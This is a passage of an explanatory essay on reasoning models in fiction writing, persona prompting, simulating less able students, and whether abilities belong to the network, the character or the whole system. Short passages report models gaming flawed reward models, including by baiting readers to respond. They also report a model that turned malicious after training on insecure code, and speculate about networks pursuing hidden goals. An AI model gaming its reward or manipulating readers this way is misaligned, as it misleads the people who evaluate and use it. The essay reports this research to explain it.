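| Provoking emotion | 70.7% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Narrative complexity | 55.0% | 52.9% | 58.6% |

The 95% intervals for all three overall preferences include 50%, so readers may have had no real preference. For GPT-5 with more reasoning, the interval runs from 46% to 81%. Each percentage comes from 140 votes, but each reader cast 20 of them, so one person's taste can shift the total a lot. If the votes were independent, 62.9% would be clearly above chance.

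The results for single qualities are more encouraging. Five of the 15 have intervals that exclude 50%, all five favour the reasoning model, R1, and four concern empathy or emotion. Chance alone would produce about one such result, but the five aren't independent, because a reader who likes a story will probably rate it highly on several qualities. Readers usually found R1's stories more moving but preferred V3's overall in most votes.

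### Why the readers disagreed

Two readers agreed on which story was better only 51.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, averaged 0.07 across all the questions. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 37%.

The readers don't seem to have been careless. Their median time per pair ranged from about two to seven minutes, and leaving out any one reader changed the overall result by at most about four points. For six of the seven, overall preference closely followed their ratings of at least one quality, but the quality that mattered most varied from reader to reader. The researchers conclude that the readers wanted different things from a story. That is plausible, but a reader who picked a favourite first and then rated it highly on everything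 would look just as consistent.

The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. This is weak evidence that some stories were clearly better. Seven coin tosses all come out the same about once in 64 tries, so chance alone would produce about one unanimous pair in 60.

The stories were probably also close in quality. An earlier study used the same scale on stories by people and by models from 2023, many of them weak. The average of five readers' ratings had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 means another panel would give the same ratings. In the new experiment the figure was about 0.27. Reaching 0.8 would take more than 50 readers, by the standard formula for pooling ratings. The experiment had only seven, so its result depends heavily on who they were.

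### Reasoning was not the only difference

The GPT pairs can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o probably also differ in their training data, design and how OpenAI trained them to behave. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average, and readers tended to like its stories more in the pairs where the difference was larger, so part of its lead may come from style.

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 make a fairer comparison because they started from the same base model and differ mainly in that DeepSeek then trained R1 to reason. Readers slightly preferred V3. But the extra training also changed R1's style, and R1's stories were 95 words longer on average, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

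Both GPT-5 settings use the same network. At the default setting, GPT-5 wrote about 7,800 tokens of reasoning per story, roughly ten times the length of the story. At the higher setting it wrote about 11,600, or 1.5 times as many, and its share of the votes rose by 2.9 points. The researchers estimate that they could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more between two such comparisons, so the extra reasoning may have helped a little or not at all.

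The researchers also couldn't turn GPT-5's reasoning off, so they compared a lot of reasoning with even more. They couldn't measure the effect of the first thousand tokens, which may provide most of the benefit. A 500-word story needs little planning, so reasoning might matter more in a novel.

### Automatic judges of fiction

The researchers also had an automatic judge score every story from 1 to 5 on each quality. For each quality, it used whichever of several open models had agreed best with people. Its scores on older stories had correlated fairly well with readers' ratings (0.64). On the new pairs, it favored the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 (98.3%), while readers gave the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of their votes. It favored R1 over V3 in 19 of 20 pairs.

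That percentage makes the judge's preference look stronger than it was. On average, the judge scored GPT-5's stories about half a point above GPT-4o's, and R1's only 0.21 points above V3's. Because the judge was so consistent, even a small difference in scores gave the same verdict nearly every time.

It isn't clear why the judge favoured reasoning models. It rated stories with shorter sentences as more engaging, which could help explain its verdicts on GPT-5, but R1 and V3 wrote sentences of almost the same length. A preference for predictable prose is an unlikely explanation. The reasoning model's story was less predictable to Llama 3.1, one of the judging models, in all 60 pairs. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) also found that the training that makes a model's own writing more predictable barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

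Automatic judges have other biases too. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found stories by humans and by models largely indistinguishable in quality, while a model judge strongly favoured those by models. In *The Silent Judge*, Mariorivad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached labels to pairs of texts, half of them from a creative-writing benchmark. Two model judges tended to prefer texts labelled "new" over those labelled "old", and "expert" over "human", without acknowledging the labels' influence.

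But in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time on a sample of 100, almost as often as people agreed with one another (91.6%). Those questions were evidently much easier to agree on. An automatic judge may therefore be a reasonable substitute for readers when they mostly agree, but when they don't, its consistency can be mistaken for a consensus among them.

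### Choosing the best of sixteen

When the attempts are stories, best-of-*n* sampling needs a judge that can recognize the best one. *STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first tested how well existing judges do this. Each test question had four stories on the same premise, and the judge had to pick the one that people had confirmed as the best, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 66.3%. Several reward models, which are verifiers trained on people's preferences, did worse than guessing. The judges were less accurate when a person had written the best story and models had written the others.

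Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, in each of which one counted as better.

- In about 6,000 pairs, people had written both stories, and the more popular one counted as better.
- In about 30,000, a model had rewritten a person's story, and the original counted as better.
- In about 10,000, two models had continued a person's story, and the better continuation was the one by the model that had seen how the author really continued it.
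- In the rest, a model had written both stories and another model chose between them.

The last group makes up more than half of the total, so the reward model learned much of its preferences from other models. It still picked the right story 75.0% of the time.

Xia and colleagues tested a new reward model on best-of-*n* sampling by having Llama 3.1 70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two people ranked the 16 stories for each premise, and a more senior person settled disagreements. The new reward model and a rival each selected one story per premise. The new model's choice ranked below the rival's in fewer than 30% of cases.

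"Inferior" here means worse than the rival's choice, not worse than the best of the 16 stories. A story that people ranked sixth would beat one they ranked ninth, so the comparison doesn't show how often the reward model found the best story or how much better its choices were than random ones.

The experiment shows that a judge can learn enough about a few people's taste to choose stories those people prefer to a rival's choices. The judge doesn't have to be very accurate for selection to help, as the calculation with imperfect judges showed. But a different panel might have ranked the 16 stories differently, and stories, unlike proofs, have no definite test for deciding which panel was right.

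Other ways of training a judge have also had some success. *LitBench* (2025) trained judges on Reddit upvotes, and a check with human readers suggested that they also worked on newly generated stories, though it is unclear what the upvotes reflect besides quality. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a judge that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with experts 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a standard reward model and 60% to 62% for two leading commercial models. Extra computation may therefore help in judging stories as well as writing them. But the reasoning judge was also trained differently from the standard one, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

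### The same model with and without reasoning

A cleaner way to test reasoning is to train the same model twice, once to reason before it answers and once to answer immediately. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) did this with small Llama and Qwen models, using the same prompts and reward model for both versions. Another model then scored each version's creative writing out of 100.

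| Starting model | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base model | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen base model | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama chat model | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen chat model | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Llama base model, no example answers | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| Qwen base model, no example answers | 50.7 | 54.0 |

Reasoning helped in five of the six pairs, and the average change was a gain of 1.7 points. The rest of the training mattered far more. The Llama chat model's score rose from 55.0 to 83.6 after training without reasoning, and to 84.3 after training with it. People checked some of the automatic results, but only for general chat, so the evidence for the gain in creative writing comes only from a model's scores.

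Reasoning can also hurt performance when the reward model is poor. With ArmoRM, a generally weaker reward model, the Llama base model scored 71.2 without reasoning and 63.3 with it. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that models that answered immediately exploited flaws in the reward with superficial tricks such as bullet lists, while those that reasoned used subtler ones, such as baiting the reader to respond.

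It is unclear whether readers would notice the 1.7-point gain. When Xia and colleagues tested the reward model from Bhaskar and colleagues' main experiments, it picked the best story only 31.0% of the time, barely better than guessing. ArmoRM picked the best story 49.7% of the time, yet training with it led to lower creative writing scores. This could be because ArmoRM is worse at something else that matters in training, or because the scores, which came from another model, don't match people's preferences.

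### Following how a story is built

Understanding how plots work presumably helps in writing a good one. In *LitVISTA*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models' understanding of plot on passages from classic fiction. They marked the words for events and asked models what each event does. An event might move the plot forward, add to the description or hold the reader in the moment. For instance, the plot moves forward when the White Rabbit runs past Alice but pauses when she considers making a daisy chain. The models also had to say which earlier or later event each one depends on.

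Ten of the models came in versions with and without reasoning. On a score that combines the two tasks, reasoning raised the scores of five and lowered the scores of the other five. GPT-5.1 rose from 0.08 to 0.36 out of 1, while DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 0.40 to 0.26. Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score for linking events from 0.05 to 0.68, but made it slightly worse at identifying what each event does.

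Linking events is closer to the logical problems that reasoning usually helps with. An event's role in a story is more open to interpretation, and the people who labelled the passages often disagreed about it, so some of the models' "mistakes" may be reasonable readings. Lu and colleagues tested only understanding, and plenty of people can write a good plot without being able to diagram it.

### Many drafts of the same plot

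Selection works best when the drafts differ. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories people posted on Reddit for the same 44 prompts. Annotators read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative, ignoring names, setting and style. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a different model and a person, annotators picked the model's story 91% of the time. Even when a person had written the first story, annotators usually judged a model's story closer to it than another person's, though there were only 11 such comparisons.

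Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the most capable models converge on a kind of average narrative, which resembles many individual human stories but lacks their variety. The chess model described in *Transcendence* outplayed the people it learned from because the most common move is often a good one. Favoring the most common choice is a handicap in fiction, because readers are most likely to have seen the most common plot before, and a character who does what they expect won't seem like a genius.

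Reasoning doesn't seem to fix the similarity between a model's stories. One study measured how often an automatic judge matched a story with another by the same model. Turning on reasoning raised this figure by about six points for Qwen3, so its stories became more alike, while the reasoning version of OLMo scored about four points lower than the ordinary one. Asking models to make each story as different as possible from the previous ones helped only a little. Raising the temperature hardly affected models already trained on people's preferences.

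Similarity between drafts limits what best-of-*n* sampling can do for fiction. If a hundred drafts share a plot, even a perfect judge can only choose the best telling of it.

### Style, depth and cleverness

For style, training seems to matter more than extra computation. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 6,000 public-domain books to expand a prompt into a plan of the whole book, then chapters and scenes, and finally the author's own prose. The model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in their company's evaluation of writing quality. It writes a long plan first, but its better style more likely comes from learning directly from published authors.

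A model may also need to learn the right kind of reasoning. For *COIG-Writer* (2025), annotators took 1,665 Chinese texts and wrote explanations of the decisions that might have led to each one. Adding the texts and explanations to a model's ordinary training data led people to prefer its Chinese writing in 62.75% of blind comparisons, but its English writing in only 46.46%. The ordinary data already contained reasoning, so the experiment did not compare reasoning with no reasoning. The added texts may also have helped as much as the explanations.

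The best evidence on psychological depth is that seven readers found GPT-5's stories more empathetic and moving than GPT-4o's, but reasoning may not be the cause. A better experiment would compare the same model with reasoning on and off, and use many more readers.

The case that extra computation helps is strongest for cleverness that can be checked, though most of the evidence comes from outside fiction. An author or a model can build a detective story around a problem with a definite answer, the kind where reasoning and search help most. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) proposes a way to measure whether a mystery succeeds, and applies it to stories by models, Conan Doyle and Agatha Christie. A fair mystery has to surprise readers while giving them clues that support the solution. Asking readers afterwards isn't enough to test this, because once they know who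 did it, they may feel they could have guessed even if the clues didn't point to the culprit.

None of these studies directly tests whether a model can write a character smarter than itself. A direct test would start with problems the model fails when it has to answer immediately. For each problem, the model would write two stories about a detective solving it, one with extra computation and one without, and someone would check whether the detective's reasoning works.

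## Can a model play someone abler than itself?

Conan Doyle chose the cases that Holmes solved, and he accepted that the real ones people brought him were much harder. A language model loses the same advantage when it goes from writing stories about a great detective to playing one in a live chat, because the user decides what to ask and the model has to come up with the detective's clever answer in its next reply.

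### One detective, two cases

Suppose the model first plays the detective in a mystery it writes. A shop's till is £270 short, and the owner suspects the new assistant. The detective glances at the figure and announces that nobody stole the money and that someone entered a £360 sale as £630. Swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and 270 is 30 times nine. The model started from this bookkeepers' trick and picked a shortage to fit it. It also made the assistant innocent, so the detective couldn't be wrong.

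Then the user, who really does own a shop, says that the till is £268 short. A single swap of digits can't explain this, because 268 isn't a multiple of nine. The detective might suggest looking for a £134 refund that someone entered as a sale, which would leave the till short by twice that amount. But any shortage can be halved, so this is only a lead. Even a £270 shortage would be weak evidence of a swap in a real shop, since about one in nine whole-pound shortages is a multiple of nine by chance.

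The model can still spend extra time on the user's case before the detective replies. It can check for swapped digits, refunds and missing entries, draft several answers and keep the best, or look up how accountants trace errors. In a text chat the detective seems to answer at once, because the reply doesn't show how much reasoning came before it. The detective can also ask for the day's receipts, which may give the model information it needs.

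The model loses the aids that depended on hindsight. It can't pick a shortage that suits its solution, plant a clue in an earlier message or declare that the detective was right. If the detective has already accused the assistant, the model can't delete the accusation. Unlike the readers who worked on Harry Potter's escape, it doesn't even know that the case has a solution.

The invented mystery also needs some preparation if the user can interrupt. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains why with the game of twenty questions. A model that has agreed to think of an object doesn't necessarily pick one. It only gives answers that fit its earlier answers, so if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits equally well. The culprit in an improvised mystery can be undecided in the same way. The model can prevent this by recording a name in hidden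 notes that stay in its prompt, or it can leave the culprit open and choose whoever best fits the conversation so far. Choosing late gives it a kind of hindsight during a live performance. It can't choose the answer this way for the user's till, because what happened to the money is already fixed.

### Asking for a cleverer answer

Early language models sometimes gave better answers when the prompt described a cleverer speaker. The blogger Scott Alexander retells one case in *janus simulators*, an early 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten. A user asked a GPT model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked "how would a super-smart AI answer this question?" and got a smart one. Alexander's explanation is that the model was continuing a text rather than trying to answer the question. A dumb answer can be a plausible continuation, but a smart one becomes more plausible when the text is about a super-smart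 AI.

This is elicitation, which means getting a model to show ability it already has unaided. Suppose a model that answers immediately gets 50 questions out of 100 right with a plain prompt and 65 with the best prompt anyone can find. If it gets 80 after reasoning, 15 of the extra correct answers come from elicitation and 15 from added computation. The super-smart AI in Alexander's story was therefore no abler than the model playing it, though it was abler than the model's first answer suggested. The story is weak evidence even for elicitation, since asking any question twice gives the model a second chance to get it right.

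Companies now train chat models to answer correctly and helpfully by default, so prompting one to act as an expert should bring out less hidden ability.

### Expert personas and accuracy

Recent experiments mostly find that calling a model an expert changes its accuracy by a few percentage points, sometimes for the worse. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B improved on the most tasks, 37%, when the prompt named a fairly specific field, such as ancient history. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11% when the field was very narrow.

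Each step up in the persona's education added only 0.7 points on average. The scale has five steps from "uneducated" to graduate level, so its two ends should differ by about 3.5 points, far less than real people would. Each step in specialisation added 0.8 points, and each step towards the right subject added 0.2. Telling a model its name or favourite colour could lower its accuracy by almost 30 points. That figure is for the worst of several names or colours on a single task, so it overstates the usual effect, but such details did lower accuracy on average.

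In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0%. Longer persona descriptions lowered it to 66.3%. In one example, they asked a small Mistral model for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. When given a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine rolls that total less than 3, when there is only one.

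Some of the lost accuracy may have little to do with knowledge. An expert persona cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on social science from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model may have stopped giving its answers in the expected form. Hu and colleagues tested mainly models with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may lose less accuracy.

Expert personas make models sound more expert. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and another model scored the answers out of five. When a program chose a suitable expert for each question, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, but clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01. The answers were also longer and had more caveats and technical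 terms. A model given an expert persona in this way resembles RandomBlue, whose chess moves look like Deep Blue's but aren't as strong.

A persona might have a bigger effect on a task with more room for improvement, but the effects of reasoning are much larger. Reasoning more than tripled Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME mathematics competition. Hidden work on the accounts should therefore help the detective much more than being described as brilliant in the prompt.

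### Is it easier to play someone less able?

A model that can solve a problem may still fail to play someone who can't. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave models 100 grade-school word problems and told them to play a student who was bad at mathematics and to make realistic mistakes. OpenAI's o1 changed its style but still got 99% right, the same as without a persona. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell by only 4.6 points.

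Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 25 points, and by 72 points when it reviewed its answer and revised it to better fit the character. So extra computation can also help a model play someone worse than itself. But the experiment didn't compare the mistakes with those of real students, and a student who gets 27% right isn't necessarily more realistic than one who gets 74%.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *HACHIMI-II*. One of their tests used science questions from Brazil's national secondary-school exam. They divided the real students into thirds by score and had a large Qwen model play each student.

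| | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| Told to act as a student | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Also given the student's profile | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 15% | 39% | 68% |

The method has the model predict the student's behaviour in the third person before writing an answer. The model summarises the student's record, predicts how the student will handle the question and at which step any mistake will occur, and turns the prediction into limits on its reply. One question asks for the average speed of someone who walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The correct answer is 12, because the 600 metres take 50 minutes. The method predicted that the student would average 10 and 15 and answer 12.5. The real student did get the question wrong, while all three versions that only played the role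 answered 12.

Knowing the right solution helps the model make such a prediction, because it can work out where the student is likely to depart from that solution. When Jiang and colleagues removed the prediction step but kept the student's profile, average accuracy on the Brazilian exam rose from 38% to 80%, about twice the real students' average.

The method predicts a student's overall score much better than it predicts which questions the student gets wrong. On the Brazilian exam, it correctly predicted whether the real student got a question right 63% of the time, but guessing that every answer was wrong would have been correct about 61% of the time. On a set of Chinese mathematics questions, the method was correct 75% of the time, while guessing that every answer was right would have been correct 83% of the time.

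An independent researcher found a similar limit in 2026 when testing whether newer models could imitate the particular mistakes of older ones. The test used 105 multiple-choice mathematics questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. Answering normally, GPT-5.4 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4o on 24 of them. When prompted to consider GPT-4o's likely mistakes first, it matched GPT-4o on 52, without writing any reasoning. Picking a wrong option at random every time would match about 35, so answering wrongly on purpose would not by itself explain the result. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that GPT-4o would nearly always succeed, so it gave the right answers.

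GPT-5.4 was apparently imitating a level of ability more than a particular model. On questions where two models had given different answers, the researcher changed only the name of the one it was supposed to imitate. GPT-5.4 kept the same answer 93% of the time, and Opus did so 97% of the time.

Playing someone less able is easy only if it doesn't matter which mistakes the model makes. Vinge's principle is that you can't fully predict someone much smarter than you, but it doesn't follow that you can predict everyone less smart. A person's mistakes depend on what that person happened to learn, misunderstand or overlook. There are more ways to go wrong on harder problems, and *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found that models imitated students' mistakes less accurately on problems the students struggled with more.

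A role is harder to sustain in live conversation. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that simulated students tend to drop their misconception at any hint of correction and solve the problem with the model's own knowledge. A model that played a detective's slow-witted assistant this way would start reasoning too well for the character as soon as the user objected.

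### Better than every player in the training data

A model can be abler than every person it learned from, which lets it play characters abler than any of them. In chess experiments on "transcendence", Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its most likely token, the 1000 and 1300 models reached a rating of about 1500. The 1500 model didn't play better than the players it learned from.

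A small example shows how the first two could do it. Three players each understand a different third of all chess positions. In those they always find the best move, and elsewhere they pick at random from four moves, one of which is the best. Each player therefore finds the best move half the time:

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2.

A model trained equally on all three learns the average of their choices. In any position, one player is certain of the best move and the other two each choose it a quarter of the time, so the model gives it a probability of (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2. Each of the three worse moves gets 1/6. At *T* = 1, the model finds the best move half the time, as each player does on average. At *T* = 0.5, it finds the best move 75% of the time, and it almost always does so as the temperature approaches zero.

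In Zhang and colleagues' theory, a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best player it imitates. They assume that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, so a perfect imitator at *T* = 1 does exactly as well as the players do on average, which can't be better than the best player does.

The players' mistakes also have to differ. If all three would fall into the same trap 60% of the time, the model at low temperature would fall into it nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues think this need for variety explains why their third model failed. They suggest that a 1000-rated player can resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a careless 2000-rated one. In common positions, the moves in the 1500 data did vary less. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because few positions from the middle of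 a game come up often enough to compare.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is consistent with the model avoiding occasional blunders.

A fictional detective could benefit in the same way from writers who know different subjects. Doyle got the racing rules wrong in "Silver Blaze", but a model that has learned from racing experts as well as detective stories can get them right. This works best for questions with a right answer that knowledgeable people agree on, and a plot has no such answer.

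Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence of ideas that a human expert couldn't have had. AlphaGo Zero could go further because it learned from moves that search had found, not from human games. A model that relies on averaging can play a detective with the knowledge of many experts and few of their errors, but averaging can't supply an insight that none of them had.

### Thinking out of character

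Hidden reasoning is one way a model can play someone abler than itself. A model playing a detective, for example, can work through a shop's accounts in its own voice and then have the detective announce the result. In the 2026 test of imitation, Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, got 37.6% of the mathematics questions right when it answered immediately and 84.8% when it reasoned first. GPT-5.4, a far newer model, got 74.4% without reasoning. If Haiku hid its reasoning and gave only the answers, it would be playing someone better at instant mathematics than either itself or GPT-5.4.

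A model's preparatory reasoning has to suit the character it is playing. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had models answer without a persona and then revise the answer in persona. This made the personas' performance less faithful to their supposed education and expertise, probably because the models stuck too closely to their first answers. That is a problem when the character is a weak student, who shouldn't start from the right answer, but much less of one when the character is a great detective. Jiang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having the model predict the student's answer instead of solving the exercise first. Revising in persona also tended to make expert personas less accurate in the smaller models, while the two largest models kept any advantage the persona had given them.

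The model has played the detective if portraying a mind means producing brilliant answers that the user can check, but not if it means reproducing how the detective thinks. The detective may claim to have seen at a glance that someone entered a refund as a sale, when the model had first tried and rejected six other explanations in its hidden reasoning.

Still, a live performance can show more ability than a scripted one. The user can ask the model's detective, unlike one in a finished story, what it would have meant if the till had held £268 too much. The model can then reason again and have the detective suggest that someone entered a £134 sale as a refund. If the detective can handle whatever variation the user thinks of, the ability isn't limited to prepared lines.

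The user might still notice the hidden work if the detective has to speak aloud without a pause, or if some replies get much more reasoning than others. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulated student's persona should keep its ability consistent across turns, and a simulated genius needs the same consistency. A detective who untangles a month of accounts and then struggles with an easy follow-up question will seem to have had help.

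## Whose brilliance is it: the model's, the character's or the whole system's?

Suppose a model works out the shopkeeper's case in hidden notes and its detective announces the result. The network might have failed without the notes, the notes can't do anything by themselves, and the detective exists only in the text, but the user sees one brilliant mind. The source is clearer in television, where Beth Harmon's chess moves in *The Queen's Gambit* came from the show's advisers. With a language model, the source of an ability affects when we should expect to see it again. If it belongs to the network, it should appear wherever people use that network. If it belongs to the character, it should disappear when the prompt names somebody else. If it belongs to the whole system, it should disappear when someone turns off the notes or the proof checker.

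### The network

The pseudonymous writer janus, who popularised the idea that language models simulate characters, imagines a machine that is given a picture and opens a window onto a parallel universe that matches it. You can watch what happens next. If the people there do something stupid, you would try a picture more likely to have clever people in it rather than blame the window.

But janus points out that this machine differs from GPT. The people behind the window have brains, and their universe contains everything a brain needs to work. GPT carries only text from one step to the next, and text describes a mind much more coarsely than neurons do. A prompt contains far too little of the machinery a character needs to think, so when a character does think, the network must be doing much of the thinking.

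Rough figures support this. At 17 bits per token, a hundred-token description of a detective holds at most 1,700 bits. A network with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds more than a trillion. Most of those parameters have little to do with detectives, but even a tiny fraction of them would hold far more than the description does.

The argument is weaker once the model has written a lot. Unlike a description of a character, a chain of thought can contain results that the network couldn't have reached in one pass, as in a long version of the puzzle with the twelve boxes. The network wrote those results and could use them, but this shows only that it is necessary. Without its notes, it would fail on a long enough version of the puzzle.

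### The character

The best argument for crediting the character is that one network can perform very differently depending on whom it portrays. For example, the Qwen model that Jiang and colleagues tested scored far higher on a science exam when predicting strong students' answers than when predicting weak students' answers. janus found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could do much better than it did with typical prompts. janus was almost certain of finding a better prompt for any task in 15 minutes, and a better one still in an hour.

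Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the same idea to today's chatbots. They argue that a model first learns to simulate many people and fictional characters by predicting text, and that further training then refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. This explains some odd results. For example, training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people, presumably because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The effect goes away if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it on request isn't a sign of malice.

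These results concern a character's personality more than its ability, and a character can think only by using the network. Marks and colleagues accept this limit, expecting the Assistant to have human-like intentions whose execution is "bounded by the LLM's actual capabilities". They give the example of a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the real boiling point. If the author didn't know, making the character a chemist wouldn't fix the mistake.

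Even so, the character can determine how much of the network's ability reaches the user. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model reached the correct answer, yes, in its hidden reasoning, but began its reply with "no", then reversed itself and apologised. The researchers suspect that it was combining two incompatible versions of the Assistant, one that answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and one that is knowledgeable.

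A dull answer can therefore come from a prompt that calls for a dull character, or from a network too weak to portray a clever one. janus adds that some prompts work badly, for instance because they are so repetitive that the model starts looping, or because they put the conclusion before the evidence, which leads the model to rationalise.

Marks and colleagues also discuss whether anything besides the character has goals. On one view, the network is an alien actor, known in AI as a shoggoth, that wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, it is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters to serve a goal that none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. These views disagree about what has goals, but the detective's arithmetic takes the same computation whichever is right.

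### The whole system

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that thinking can extend beyond the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls it. They argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it should count as part of his mind. It matters to their argument that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents.

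A chain of thought meets these conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does. Every later pass can read it, and the model usually relies on it, though not always, as the arithmetic example shows. By the same reasoning, the ability to solve a hard problem belongs jointly to the network, its notes, the program that samples attempts and the verifier that picks one.

Philosophers had already debated a similar question about John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him how to respond to Chinese characters. His replies are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese.

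Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that he would have two separate sets of abilities. He could answer questions in Chinese about a story but couldn't say in English what it was about. The two sides disagree about understanding, which is harder to settle than ability. The replies are equally good whoever or whatever understands them, and the man couldn't have written them without the rules.

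Another objection is that the system has no clear boundary. If everything that helps produce a computer proof is part of the system, then so is the power station that supplies the electricity. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa joke that, on the view they oppose, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a tool doesn't become part of a mind just because a mind uses it.

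A practical way to decide what an ability belongs to, without settling whether tools can think, is to include everything you would need to bring to the next problem to do equally well. That includes electricity, but electricity is available for every problem, so mentioning it explains nothing. A proof checker is worth mentioning because it is useful for some problems and useless for others.

### Taking away one part at a time

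To find out more precisely what each part contributes, researchers can remove it and measure how much worse the system does. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, lost more than 2,000 rating points without its search.

The losses from removing each part can add up to more than the whole system's performance, because parts often depend on each other. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, and an exact verifier checks each one. Without the verifier, the program has to pick an attempt at random.

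| | No verifier | Exact verifier |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2% | 2% |
| 100 attempts | 2% | 87% |

Removing either the verifier or the other 99 attempts lowers the system's score by 85 points, and removing the model lowers it by all 87. These three losses total 257 points, though the whole system scores only 87. The verifier alone can't be credited with 85 of those 87 points because, by the same reasoning, the extra attempts would also get credit for them.

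The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide such a total. It is the average amount a part adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of adding the parts. Here, the model gets about 30 points and the other two parts about 28 each. These shares add up to the total, but they come from a rule for dividing credit fairly and don't measure how much of the thinking each part did.

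The losses can also add up to too little. If two proofreaders would each catch the same error, removing only one of them changes nothing, but that doesn't mean neither is useful.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing part, especially when that part is a person. If a novelist loses an excellent editor, the novel will suffer more with no editor than with an average one.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

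On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function have real part exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This limits how far the number of primes can stray from the usual estimate. Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, in about 17 million lines. Claude had also produced a version in ordinary language of more than 250,000 pages, but TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty".

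Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how the two found the proof. It derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, which comes down to counting the points on a curve. Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero at each point. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, so there can be at most *D* points. If each zero counts *m* times, there can be at most *D*/*m* points, a much tighter limit when *m* is large.

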